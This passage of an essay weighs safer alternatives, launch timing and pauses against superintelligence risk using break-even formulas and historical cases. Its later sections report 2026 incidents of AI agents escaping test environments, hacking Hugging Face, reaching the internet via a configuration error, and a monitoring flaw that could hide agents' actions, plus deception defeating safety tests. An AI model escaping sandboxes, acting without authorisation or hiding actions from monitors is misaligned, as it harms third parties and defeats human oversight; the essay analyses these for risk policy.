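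Supporters replied that the alternative will sometimes be that bad. They suggested that if history started again from 1940, there might be at least a 10% chance of a war in which people had to choose between a dangerous weapon and conquest. With one such chance each century, people would face a forced gamble about once in a thousand years. If each gamble carried a three-in-a-million risk of extinction, the expected time to extinction would be about 333 million years. They also doubted that any rational agent plans over the lifetime of the universe.

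They can therefore admit that safer options are common. If 999 in every 1,000 dangerous choices come with a harmless alternative, extinction takes a thousand times longer to arrive, but it is still certain if the remaining choices keep coming forever and their risks don't shrink. One terrible war doesn't show that people will always face such choices.

The critics have to show that a less dangerous option would provide enough of the benefit and that people know about it when they choose. Showing only that the option exists isn't enough. A heart patient, for example, can always decline surgery and take aspirin.

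### The break-even risk with three options

With a third option, the gamble has to beat whichever alternative is better. As before, catastrophe is worth 0, refusal A and a successful gamble B. The third option is worth S if it goes well and has a chance q of ending in catastrophe. The gamble is best when

(1 − p)B > A and (1 − p)B > (1 − q)S

so the break-even risk is

p = 1 − (the larger of A and (1 − q)S)/B

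In Bostrom's go/no-go model, refusal is worth 1 and success 35, which gives a break-even risk of 97%. An alternative worth 80% as much as success, or 28, with a 1% risk of catastrophe has an expected utility of 0.99 × 28, or about 27.7. If that alternative is available, the break-even risk falls to 1 − 27.7/35, or about 21%. A gamble with a 50% risk of extinction is therefore much better than refusal but worse than this alternative.

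If S is a fixed fraction s of B, and the third option is better than refusal, the formula becomes

p = 1 − s(1 − q)

The size of the prize has disappeared. If success were worth 350 instead of 35, the break-even risk against refusal would rise to 99.7%, but against an alternative worth 80% as much it would still be 21%. The table uses this formula:

| Value of the safer option, as a share of success | Break-even risk if it is riskless | Break-even risk if it has a 1% risk | Break-even risk if it has a 10% risk |
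|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90.1% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 50.5% | 55% |
| 80% | 20% | 20.8% | 28% |
| 95% | 5% | 6% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 10.9% |

A risk-neutral person who rejects a gamble with a 5% risk of extinction in favor of a riskless substitute must think the substitute is worth at least 95% as much as success. That is a strong claim when the promised prize is enormous. A risk-averse person can reject the gamble even if the substitute is worth less than that. With Buchak's weighting r(p) = p², the alternative worth 28 lowers the break-even risk from 83% to about 11%.

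A substitute is worth less if it might not work. Suppose it has a 50% chance of providing its benefit and otherwise leaves people with the status quo. Its expected utility falls to 0.99 × (0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × 1), or about 14.4, and the break-even risk rises from 21% to 59%. This assumes people cannot try the substitute first and take the gamble if it fails. Having that option would make the substitute more valuable.

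### Trinity and the atmosphere

On 16 July 1945, scientists from Los Alamos exploded the first nuclear weapon near Alamogordo, New Mexico. According to *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021), the highest political authority had set the project's goal of building a weapon powerful enough to end the war.

Some of the physicists had worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that each fusion would release enough energy to cause more, until the whole atmosphere burned. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues analysed this danger in a report dated August 1946, a year after the test, though the calculations had begun in 1942. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* calls their arguments against a runaway reaction convincing. It adds that they admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more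 complicated way than they had assumed, and wanted more work on the question.

Popular accounts attribute an estimate of a three-in-a-million chance of ignition to the bomb makers. The report did not give that estimate, which seems to come from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. In her account, three in a million was the highest risk Compton would have accepted, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later said that the physicists had shown ignition to be impossible and had never treated it as a matter of odds. Enrico Fermi reportedly took bets on ignition on the morning of the test, but this is weak evidence of what he believed, because nobody could have collected on a bet that the world would burn.

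There were alternatives that could not have ignited the atmosphere. Germany had already surrendered. The United States could have invaded Japan, continued the blockade and conventional bombing, offered better terms of surrender, or waited for the Soviet Union to enter the war. Skipping the test and using the bomb anyway would not have been safer, since the first explosion would then have happened over Japan with the same chance of ignition. (The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima was in fact a design that nobody had tested.)

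Suppose the bomb would save 200,000 lives compared with an invasion, even after subtracting the more than 100,000 people the two bombs killed. Historians dispute such numbers. About 2.4 billion people were alive in 1945, so if every death counts equally and only existing people matter, the break-even risk of extinction is 200,000 divided by 2.4 billion, or 1 in 12,000. If better surrender terms or a blockade would have saved 150,000 of those lives, the bomb's advantage falls to 50,000 lives and the break-even risk to 1 in 48,000. A risk of three in a million, or about 1 in 333,000, would be acceptable in either case.

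The conclusion reverses if future people count. If humanity would otherwise have 10,000 generations of the same size, even saving the full 200,000 lives would justify an extinction risk of only 1 in 120 million. The critics are right that a safer option was available in 1945, and that someone who counted enough future generations should have taken it if the risk really was three in a million. For someone who counted only people then alive, the safer options would have led to too many deaths.

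Supporters of the extinction argument have replied that the history supports them, because it shows fairly rational people risking igniting the atmosphere for something less than their own survival. But if Bethe's account is correct, the physicists went ahead because they thought there was no danger, so they did not knowingly take that risk.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned how to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying kinds of recombinant DNA experiment until they knew more about the hazards.

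The feared outcomes were new epidemics, cancers and infections that antibiotics could not treat. These would have been disasters, but few people expected them to end humanity, so this was at most a borderline existential risk. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and chose a middle course between continuing the moratorium and dropping it. Most of the work would resume, with precautions that matched the suspected danger of each experiment, while a few of the most dangerous kinds of experiment would stay on hold. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened strains of bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US government issued guidelines along these lines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as researchers gained experience.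 Researchers produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982.

The three-option formula shows how much this kind of alternative can matter. Suppose recombinant DNA would make the whole future 1% better than a permanent ban would. If a ban is the only alternative, the break-even risk is just under 1%. If precautions removed all the danger but reduced that gain by 2%, working without them would be justified only at a risk below about 1 in 5,000.

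No epidemic followed, but that doesn't show the precautions prevented one. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to think the moratorium had been a mistake. If the experiments were harmless from the start, the safer option removed no risk and delayed the research. It could still have been the right choice given the evidence available in 1975, just as Jill was right to prescribe John the safe drug even though one of the other two would have cured him.

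### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or fight it effectively. The viruses and many of the predators that limit ordinary bacteria would probably not control it either. It might then spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists did not estimate how likely this was, and thought a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade to build. Some of them had been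 working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that it would be safe. It did not recommend stopping research on mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. Chemists can already make small mirror molecules without a living cell. A mirror bacterium might make large ones more cheaply, but cheaper production of some drugs would improve humanity's future only slightly, so the break-even risk is very low even if there is no other way to make them.

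The line between the two kinds of research is not perfectly clear. A mirror version of the ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, would help chemists make long mirror proteins, but it would also supply one of the main missing parts of a mirror cell. Each useful step can make the dangerous organism easier to build, and biologists disagree about where to stop.

A safer option is easier to find when people can separate the benefit from the hazard. In both biological cases, scientists mostly wanted particular products or knowledge, which they could get without releasing a dangerous organism. At Trinity, people wanted the same explosion they feared. The proposed substitutes for superintelligence all depend on separating its benefits from its hazards.

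### Narrow AI and Scientist AI

Narrow AI systems, which work in a single field, already contribute to biology, chemistry and drug discovery. The best-known example is software that predicts how proteins fold. These systems are good evidence that AI can be useful to science without being generally superhuman, but much weaker evidence that narrow AI could cure ageing. Knowing a protein's shape is only one step towards a treatment, and researchers must then test the treatment in people.

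*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed proposal for a more powerful substitute. The paper traces much of the danger of advanced AI to agency, the capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories that might account for the data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system would keep no memory from one question to the next. It would learn from a fixed set of data, so it could not score better by changing the world.

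The Scientist AI could help plan research by looking for the experiments likely to reduce its uncertainty the most. An experiment can help decide between two theories only if they predict different results. People would run the experiments, and the results would go into the data for the next round. Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail that would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

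The paper sets out a research plan, and its evidence for the benefits comes mainly from existing narrow systems. It acknowledges that, with limited computing power, the system could miss the best theory, and that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next to achieve a goal and telling it what happened. The paper also leaves open whether a guardrail would be enough to control a powerful agent that hid its goals, and it accepts that humanity might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. For that purpose, a Scientist AI would be a step towards building such an agent, so humanity would still have to take the risk.

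A Scientist AI could provide more or less of the benefit depending on what people want from superintelligence. A system that only answers questions leaves people to do the work, so it might bring much less growth than full automation. But in Jones's second model, longer lives can matter much more than growth. With a curvature in consumption of 2, the break-even risk for an AI that halved the death rate and brought infinite consumption is 30%. It would fall to about 6% if a riskless research tool could achieve the same reduction in the death rate while consumption kept growing at 2% a year.

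### Evidence that Scientist AI would be safe

A substitute also has to be safer than the gamble. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that a Scientist AI's predictor would probably not develop dangerous goals. The predictor would learn from text that separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The aim is for it to treat a person's expression of greed or fear as a fact about that person rather than something to imitate.

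The central result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If predictors were chosen at random before training and grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C limits the factor by which training can raise that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

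The authors expect R to be tiny because a serious disaster would require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, the predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each. If each of the 10,000 errors had an independent chance of 1 in 100, the chance of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, because real errors need not be independent. A single flaw that made the predictor overlook one kind of danger could produce thousands of errors at once.

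Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. But nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Experiments that found many dangerous predictors could show that a claimed value of R is too low, but finding none would not prove that the value is right. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the text-labeling step must achieve, but they do not provide a finished method for it and leave tests of it to future work. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or larger systems that use the predictor as a component of an agent.

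The proposed guardrail also treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice. It compares the log-odds of a specified harm, log(p/(1 − p)), with and without the answer, and blocks the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% increases the log-odds by about 0.69, so the guardrail blocks it. An answer that raises the chance from 10% to 14% increases the log-odds by about 0.38, so the guardrail allows it, although it adds 40 times as much risk. A low enough limit would block both, but would also block more answers that are useful. The proposal leaves situations in which abstaining is itself risky to a separate analysis, and existential gambles are often such situations.

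The formal argument makes the proposal more precise, but it does not yet justify setting the acceptable risk at a figure like 1%. Someone who thinks a Scientist AI has only a 10% chance of providing 80% of the benefit, and would otherwise leave the status quo unchanged, should still accept a risk of up to about 90% on Bostrom's valuation. That person has good reason to fund research on the proposal, but it gives them only a weak reason to reject the gamble.

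### Medical progress without superintelligence

If people want superintelligence mainly for longer lives, ordinary medical research is an obvious alternative. Global life expectancy has risen from about 46 years in 1950 to about 73 now, largely because fewer children die and doctors can prevent or treat more infections and heart disease. But no one is known to have lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. Medicine has helped many more people reach old age, but there is no proof yet that it can extend life by centuries.

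The table gives the break-even risk for a superintelligence that would let people live another 1,400 years, if medicine alone could safely provide the years in the first column:

| Average remaining life with medical progress alone | Every year counts equally | Curvature in life-years of 0.26 | Curvature in life-years of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years (no progress) | 97% | 93% | 30% |
| 60 years | 96% | 90% | 27% |
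| 200 years | 86% | 76% | 18% |
| 700 years | 50% | 40% | 7% |

Twenty extra years of life would be an extraordinary achievement for medicine, but they would barely change the result in any column. Bostrom's case for the gamble therefore holds even if a good substitute exists, unless the substitute can also slow ageing dramatically. But on the full-cup view, where years after seventy add little, ordinary medicine could provide nearly everything worth having.

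The comparison is somewhat unfair to medicine, because the 1,400-year figure depends on superintelligence curing ageing, whereas the forecast for medicine extrapolates from its past record. If a superintelligence that spared humanity had only a 10% chance of curing ageing and otherwise gave people 60 years, they would get 194 years on average. Medicine that safely provided 60 years would then lower the break-even risk from 79% to 69%.

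If future generations count, a safer alternative to advanced AI greatly lowers the break-even risk only if humanity would otherwise never reach most of its potential. Suppose a permanent ban on advanced AI would leave humanity with 10% of that potential. The break-even risk is then 90%. An alternative that eventually reached 90% of the potential with a 1% risk of catastrophe would lower it to about 11%.

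### When safer options run out

A good alternative is useless if another danger destroys humanity before the alternative can help. Suppose the alternative is the earlier one, worth 28 with a 1% risk, and that a successful gamble would remove the other danger at once. If that danger has a 20% chance of destroying humanity before the alternative can help, the break-even risk for the gamble rises from 21% to 37%. If the chance is 90%, the break-even risk rises to 92%.

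The chance to use a safer option can also pass. A treatment that is 30 years away is no alternative for someone with five years to live, even if it will help their grandchildren. And if a rival will take the risk anyway, everyone can still be exposed to most of the danger, however carefully one group chooses.

Some substitutes carry risks that people haven't noticed. Medical progress may be one of them, because of the engineered pandemics that Clancy considers. Over 50 years, the biosecurity experts' forecast in his paper adds up to a 1.1% chance of extinction, and the superforecasters' forecast to less than 0.01%. If the experts are right, 50 years of ordinary science is not risk-free, although a society that built superintelligence might face the same danger. When an alternative is worth 80% as much as the gamble's success, each percentage point of risk in the alternative raises the gamble's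 break-even risk by 0.8 points.

A gamble can still be the worse choice when the alternative carries a hidden risk. If the alternative's true risk were 15% instead of 1%, the gamble would break even at a 32% risk, so a 50% risk would be too high.

### How often is "usually"?

In all three historical cases, people could have chosen something less likely to cause the feared catastrophe. In the two biological cases, the alternative also seems to have offered most of the benefit. If Trinity is counted as having no good substitute, two of the three cases had one. Even if the three were a random sample of dangerous decisions, a standard 95% confidence interval for the proportion of such decisions with a good substitute would run from about 9% to 99%.

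These cases are not a random sample. As with the fossil record, only survivors can look back, which could make the past seem safer than it was. Easy alternatives may also be more common than the famous cases suggest, because an engineer who notices a danger early and changes the design leaves no famous dilemma behind. But scientists publicise a warning partly because they think others can still change course, so cases like Asilomar and mirror life are easier to remember than cases where everyone thought the danger was unavoidable.

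To show that a safer option is usually available, someone would have to collect dangerous proposals before knowing how they turned out, and record what else people could have done in each case and how much of the benefit the alternative would have provided. Even a reliable frequency from such a list might not apply to superintelligence. Most of the proposals would probably concern a particular weapon, organism or product, whereas people hope that superintelligence will provide almost everything at once, and it is much harder to find a substitute for something that broad.

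## What waiting buys and what it costs

Even if nothing else offers most of the benefits of superintelligence, people could build it later, after more work on making it safe. Damon Binder's 2021 model of when to launch and Bostrom's later model lead to the same rule for when to stop waiting.

### The risk at which to act

Suppose a launch today would end in catastrophe with probability p, and safety work reduces p at a rate r. (If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.) As in Bostrom's go/no-go model, m₀ and m₁ are a person's yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch, so someone alive when a launch succeeds can expect to live another 1/m₁ years.

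Waiting one more year cuts the chance of catastrophe by about rp, which adds rp/m₁ years to life expectancy. The person also gets to live through the year itself. But they have a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which would cost them (1 − p)/m₁ expected years. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

rp/m₁ + 1 > m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and rearranging shows that people should act once the risk has fallen to

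p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk is already below this threshold, they should act at once. Binder's model maximises the chance that humanity survives, so its hazards are yearly chances of extinction. In the model, success ends the danger for good, so m₁ is zero and the rule becomes p = m₀/(m₀ + r).

In one example, launching now carries a 50% risk of human extinction, and each year of waiting cuts that risk by a tenth. A person whose yearly chance of death is 1 in 40 now, and would be 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch, should want the launch after about 9 years, when the risk reaches 19%. If only humanity's survival matters and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the launch should wait 38 years, until the risk is about 1%.

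| | Launch now | Launch after 9 years | Launch after 38 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch | 50% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Average remaining life of people alive now | 700 years | 910 years | 565 years |
| Total chance of extinction, with the background hazard | 50% | 19% | 4.6% |

The best launch date on one view is a bad one on the other. Waiting 38 years is worse for existing people than launching immediately at even odds, because most of them would die before the launch.

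Bostrom's version overstates how many people would die during a short wait. He turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% yearly chance of death, or about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8%, because most people are young and unlikely to die soon. At a constant 0.8%, existing people should wait about 20 years, until the extinction risk is 6%. Their death rate would rise as they aged, so under his other assumptions the best wait is between 9 and 20 years.

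The value of life after success largely determines the result of the go/no-go model, but it hardly affects when to launch. If that life were infinitely good, the risk at which to launch would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. People miss out on it whether they die in a catastrophe or before the launch, so making it better increases both losses equally.

Discounting future years by 3% a year postpones the launch from 9 years to 11, because the centuries gained count for less. But if life after success is also twice as good, the same discount rate brings the launch forward from 9 years to 7. Bostrom explains that an impatient person then loses more by waiting for the better life to begin.

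### Fast and slow progress

The rule gives these dates for an initial risk of 50%:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Existing people should act | For humanity's survival, act |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | now, at 50% | after 170 years, at 9% |
| 3% | after 4 years, at 44% | after 90 years, at 3% |
| 10% | after 9 years, at 19% | after 38 years, at 0.9% |
| 20% | after 7 years, at 10% | after 21 years, at 0.4% |
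| 50% | after 4 years, at 3% | after 8 years, at 0.1% |
| 90% | after 2 years, at 1% | after 3 years, at 0.04% |

An early launch is better for existing people when safety work progresses either very fast or very slowly. If the work cuts the risk by 90% a year, nearly all the benefit comes within two years. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting a year lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but a larger share of people die during that year. The longest waits, nearly ten years, are best when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

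The same pattern holds for humanity's survival, but an immediate launch is best only if safety progress is far slower. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, even a 1% yearly fall in the launch risk justifies waiting for generations. Under Binder's rule, launching at any risk short of certain extinction would be better than waiting if safety work achieved nothing, because a constant background hazard makes eventual extinction certain.

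The rule also compares acting now only with acting slightly later, which can mislead when progress is uneven. Suppose safety work will achieve nothing for five years and then cut the risk from 50% to 5%. A short delay now would not reduce the risk, so the rule implies launching immediately, which would give an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting for the breakthrough would give about 1,180.

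### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom expects progress to be uneven. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine it directly, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with the research. He divides the time after that into a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the pace from before the system existed, and then a long period in which little improves.

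Suppose, using invented rates, that the risk is 20% when the system is ready, then falls at 90% a year for three months, 50% a year for the next twelve, and 5% a year after that. The risk drops to 11% after three months and to under 6% after fifteen. Once the rate slows to 5% a year, existing people should launch at any risk below 32%, so they should launch then. If they had instead waited fifteen months before the system existed, with the risk falling at 5% a year, it would have dropped only from 20% to about 19%.

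Bostrom sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts a few months to a few years. In some, it is worth speeding up the earlier research to reach the period of rapid progress sooner.

That advice assumes a system does little harm before launch. But in 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked real organisations before any public release. If building and testing a system is dangerous, reaching that stage sooner brings forward the danger as well as the safety work. Bostrom acknowledges that nearly finished systems could make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make bioweapons. He treats this as a reason to keep the final pause short, but it is also a reason not to hurry to build such systems.

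Medical progress would justify a longer wait. In Bostrom's model, if a treatment for ageing cut people's yearly chance of death to a tenth of what it is now, they should wait about 32 years in the first example, until the risk was under 2%. Existing people and future generations would then want almost the same date.

### Tests instead of a date

Nobody will know the exact risk when the system is ready, but tests may provide evidence about it. Bostrom models this with seven equally likely starting risks: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the system's risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

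Before any testing, the average risk is 50%, and the first round of safety work lowers it to 40%. Passing the first test then lowers the estimate to 24%, while failing it raises the estimate to 64%. After a second round of work, the estimate is 13% if the system has passed both tests and 56% if it has failed both.

If the launch date is fixed, people will launch on that date whatever the tests show. It is better to have a policy that specifies whether to launch or keep working for each possible set of test results. Under Bostrom's best policy, people launch a system early if it keeps passing tests and hold it back if it keeps failing. Testing can therefore shorten or lengthen the average wait, and it can even raise the average risk at launch, but it always increases expected utility.

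How well a policy works depends on its tests. Bostrom's tests are weak, since they can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but deception doesn't distort their results. If systems could conceal their behaviour from testers, they could pass more often than they should, and a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety. In October 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

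The people in charge must also be willing to change their plans after a bad result, or testing won't affect what they do. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

### Keeping the choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a general argument for this kind of waiting in 1974. They considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. Development is irreversible, but people who preserve the area can still develop it later if that turns out to be better. Preservation is therefore worth more than its immediate benefits, even to someone with no aversion to risk. Economists call the extra amount option value.

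The same reasoning applies to an existential gamble. Suppose success is worth 4, a safe refusal 1 and extinction 0, so the break-even risk is 75%. Suppose also that the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average risk is then 50%, so gambling now has an expected utility of 2, which is better than refusing. But if research will reveal the true risk, people can wait and gamble only if it is 10%, for an expected utility of 3.6, and otherwise refuse and keep the 1. Waiting is then worth 2.3 on average, so it is better than gambling now unless the delay destroys more than about 13% of that value.

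Information has this value only if it could change the decision. With Bostrom's ratio of 35, the break-even risk is 97%, so people would gamble whether the risk was 10% or 90%, and learning which it was wouldn't help them. Someone who accepts that ratio has a good reason to wait only if safety work will lower the risk or reveal how to lower it.

People must also be able to learn about the risk without taking the gamble. In a 2023 paper on regulating transformative technologies, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a society that adopts a new technology sector by sector and learns over time whether it is likely to cause disasters. In their model, the best adoption path starts slowly and speeds up. If damage from misuse grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a disaster would do more harm.

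Gradual adoption works well for dangers that cause smaller accidents first. Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so people would have to infer the danger from failures they survived. A few years without such failures would be reassuring only if a dangerous system would probably have caused some in that time.

### Pausing when AI brings growth

In 2024, Houlden extended Jones's first model, in which consumption grows only while society runs a risky AI. He added ordinary growth of 2% a year, which gives people more to lose and reduces what AI adds. With nearly logarithmic utility, AI growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

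Houlden then lets society pause before switching the AI on. With AI growth of 30%, a six-month pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause increases welfare only if the curvature in consumption is low and either people discount the future lightly or the pause achieves the larger cut. In the best case, it makes the future 3.27% more valuable. When it reduces welfare, it makes the future up to about 0.4% less valuable, because people have to wait for the growth.

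Houlden first found that when society could choose any length of pause, it was best not to pause at all if the curvature in consumption was well above 1. He corrected this in August 2025 because his program had found a local optimum, a plan that was better than slightly different plans but worse than a very different one. With new code, pausing was best in some of these cases.

The correction matters because high curvature otherwise makes Jones's planner cautious, and it seemed odd that a cautious planner would never wait for a safer AI. In new calculations using Houlden's model, with a curvature in consumption of 2 and a yearly risk that falls by about 10% for each year of waiting, the best pause is about 5 years at a discount rate of 4% and about 24 years at 1%. These pauses raise welfare by only 0.2% and 1.2% respectively, because at that curvature even a perfectly safe AI would add little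 to the welfare people already have.

### Paying for safety

Houlden warns that a pause by itself is unlikely to make AI safer, and says it should come with investment in safety research. In the stopping rule, such investment raises r, the yearly fall in risk. If it doubled r from 10% to 20%, existing people would launch after 7 years instead of 9, and at a risk of 10% instead of 19%. Their average remaining life would rise from 910 to about 1,060 years. Investment can therefore make the launch both earlier and safer, while waiting alone makes it safer only by making it later.

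In a 2025 paper, Jones asks how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI. He compares this risk with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. In most of the cases he considers, the best policy is to spend at least 1% of output every year on reducing the risk, even if we give no weight to future generations.

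The figures behind his earlier models show why the amount is so large. If an American's life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Even a programme that cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10,000 per person.

How much to spend on safety depends mainly on whether the spending would reduce the risk. Early spending may achieve little if the important experiments have to wait for a more advanced system. Returns also diminish as spending grows, because researchers try the most promising ideas first. But a society that spends almost nothing on safety is probably far from the point where more spending would achieve little, so it has less reason to accept either a long delay or a dangerous launch before it has tried spending more.

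### The pauses of 2026

AI companies began to pause parts of their work in the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites this incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. As Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

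Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then halted some of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links the decision to agents that had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during tests.

In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired these flaws and found no easy route out that agents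 could have used without its monitors noticing. METR and Redwood have not verified OpenAI's repairs to the weaknesses that the two groups found in their own review, as The Straits Times reported.

The longest delay so far is Anthropic's, and it did not follow an incident. On 30 November, the company's chief executive announced that it had put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, for its next model (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic says it has corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems and is moving over 100 employees to safety and alignment work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. As of early December, pretraining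 was still on hold, and the company had said it would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

The company also began waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to develop more capable successors. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

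Pauses this short can be worthwhile even if they reduce risk only slightly. If a six-week pause delayed a successful superintelligence by the full six weeks, about 7 million people, or 0.09% of those alive, would die in the meantime. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the pause would benefit existing people if it cut that risk by more than 0.08 percentage points. If the goal is humanity's survival and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, a cut of about 0.01 points would be enough.

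The companies' reports do not show whether the pauses achieved even that. Repairing a flaw that had let agents reach the internet is a real gain, but 18,000 repairs could reduce the chance of extinction a great deal or hardly at all. Better security also does not show whether a much more capable system would have the right goals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi similarly criticizes Amodei's belief that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate.

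### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause might come too early, seem pointless and leave people less willing to try again. Work might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. Enforcing a ban might lead to tyranny, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

The events of 2026 count against the first of these fears, at least for short pauses, because none of the completed pauses became a permanent ban. OpenAI paused twice in two months, and Anthropic followed its summer pause with a longer delay. Some critics of the list had argued that a pause might have looked pointless in 2023 but would not in 2026, because the danger had become easier to see.

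But these pauses were all voluntary, the kind Bostrom already considered least likely to backfire. A company that is ahead can use some of its lead for extra safety work, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. His worries about tyranny, secret programmes and conflict between countries mostly concern government bans, which were not tested in 2026.

The main weakness of a voluntary pause is that it has to be short. Bostrom estimates that the leading company is a few months ahead. Both companies have acknowledged that they lose ground by slowing down, and OpenAI wants common standards so that competitors cannot gain an advantage when another company is cautious. If a rival keeps going, the pause may only put a less careful company in the lead.

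A pause can also be less complete than it looks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the delay. If progress in algorithms and hardware accumulates while training stops, the next model may be a larger leap, with less time to adjust to each step. Bostrom lists this as a danger. It is too early to judge whether Anthropic's delay will have this effect, because no model trained after it exists yet.

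Amodei wants laws to replace voluntary restraint. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his proposal for a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors, except in safety work. Regulators could also block a model that passed a given level of capability without corresponding improvements in safety. This resembles the best policy in Bostrom's testing model, since the length of the wait would depend on the evidence. Bostrom thinks such a rule might be better than an outright ban but hard to specify, and Amodei has not proposed thresholds.

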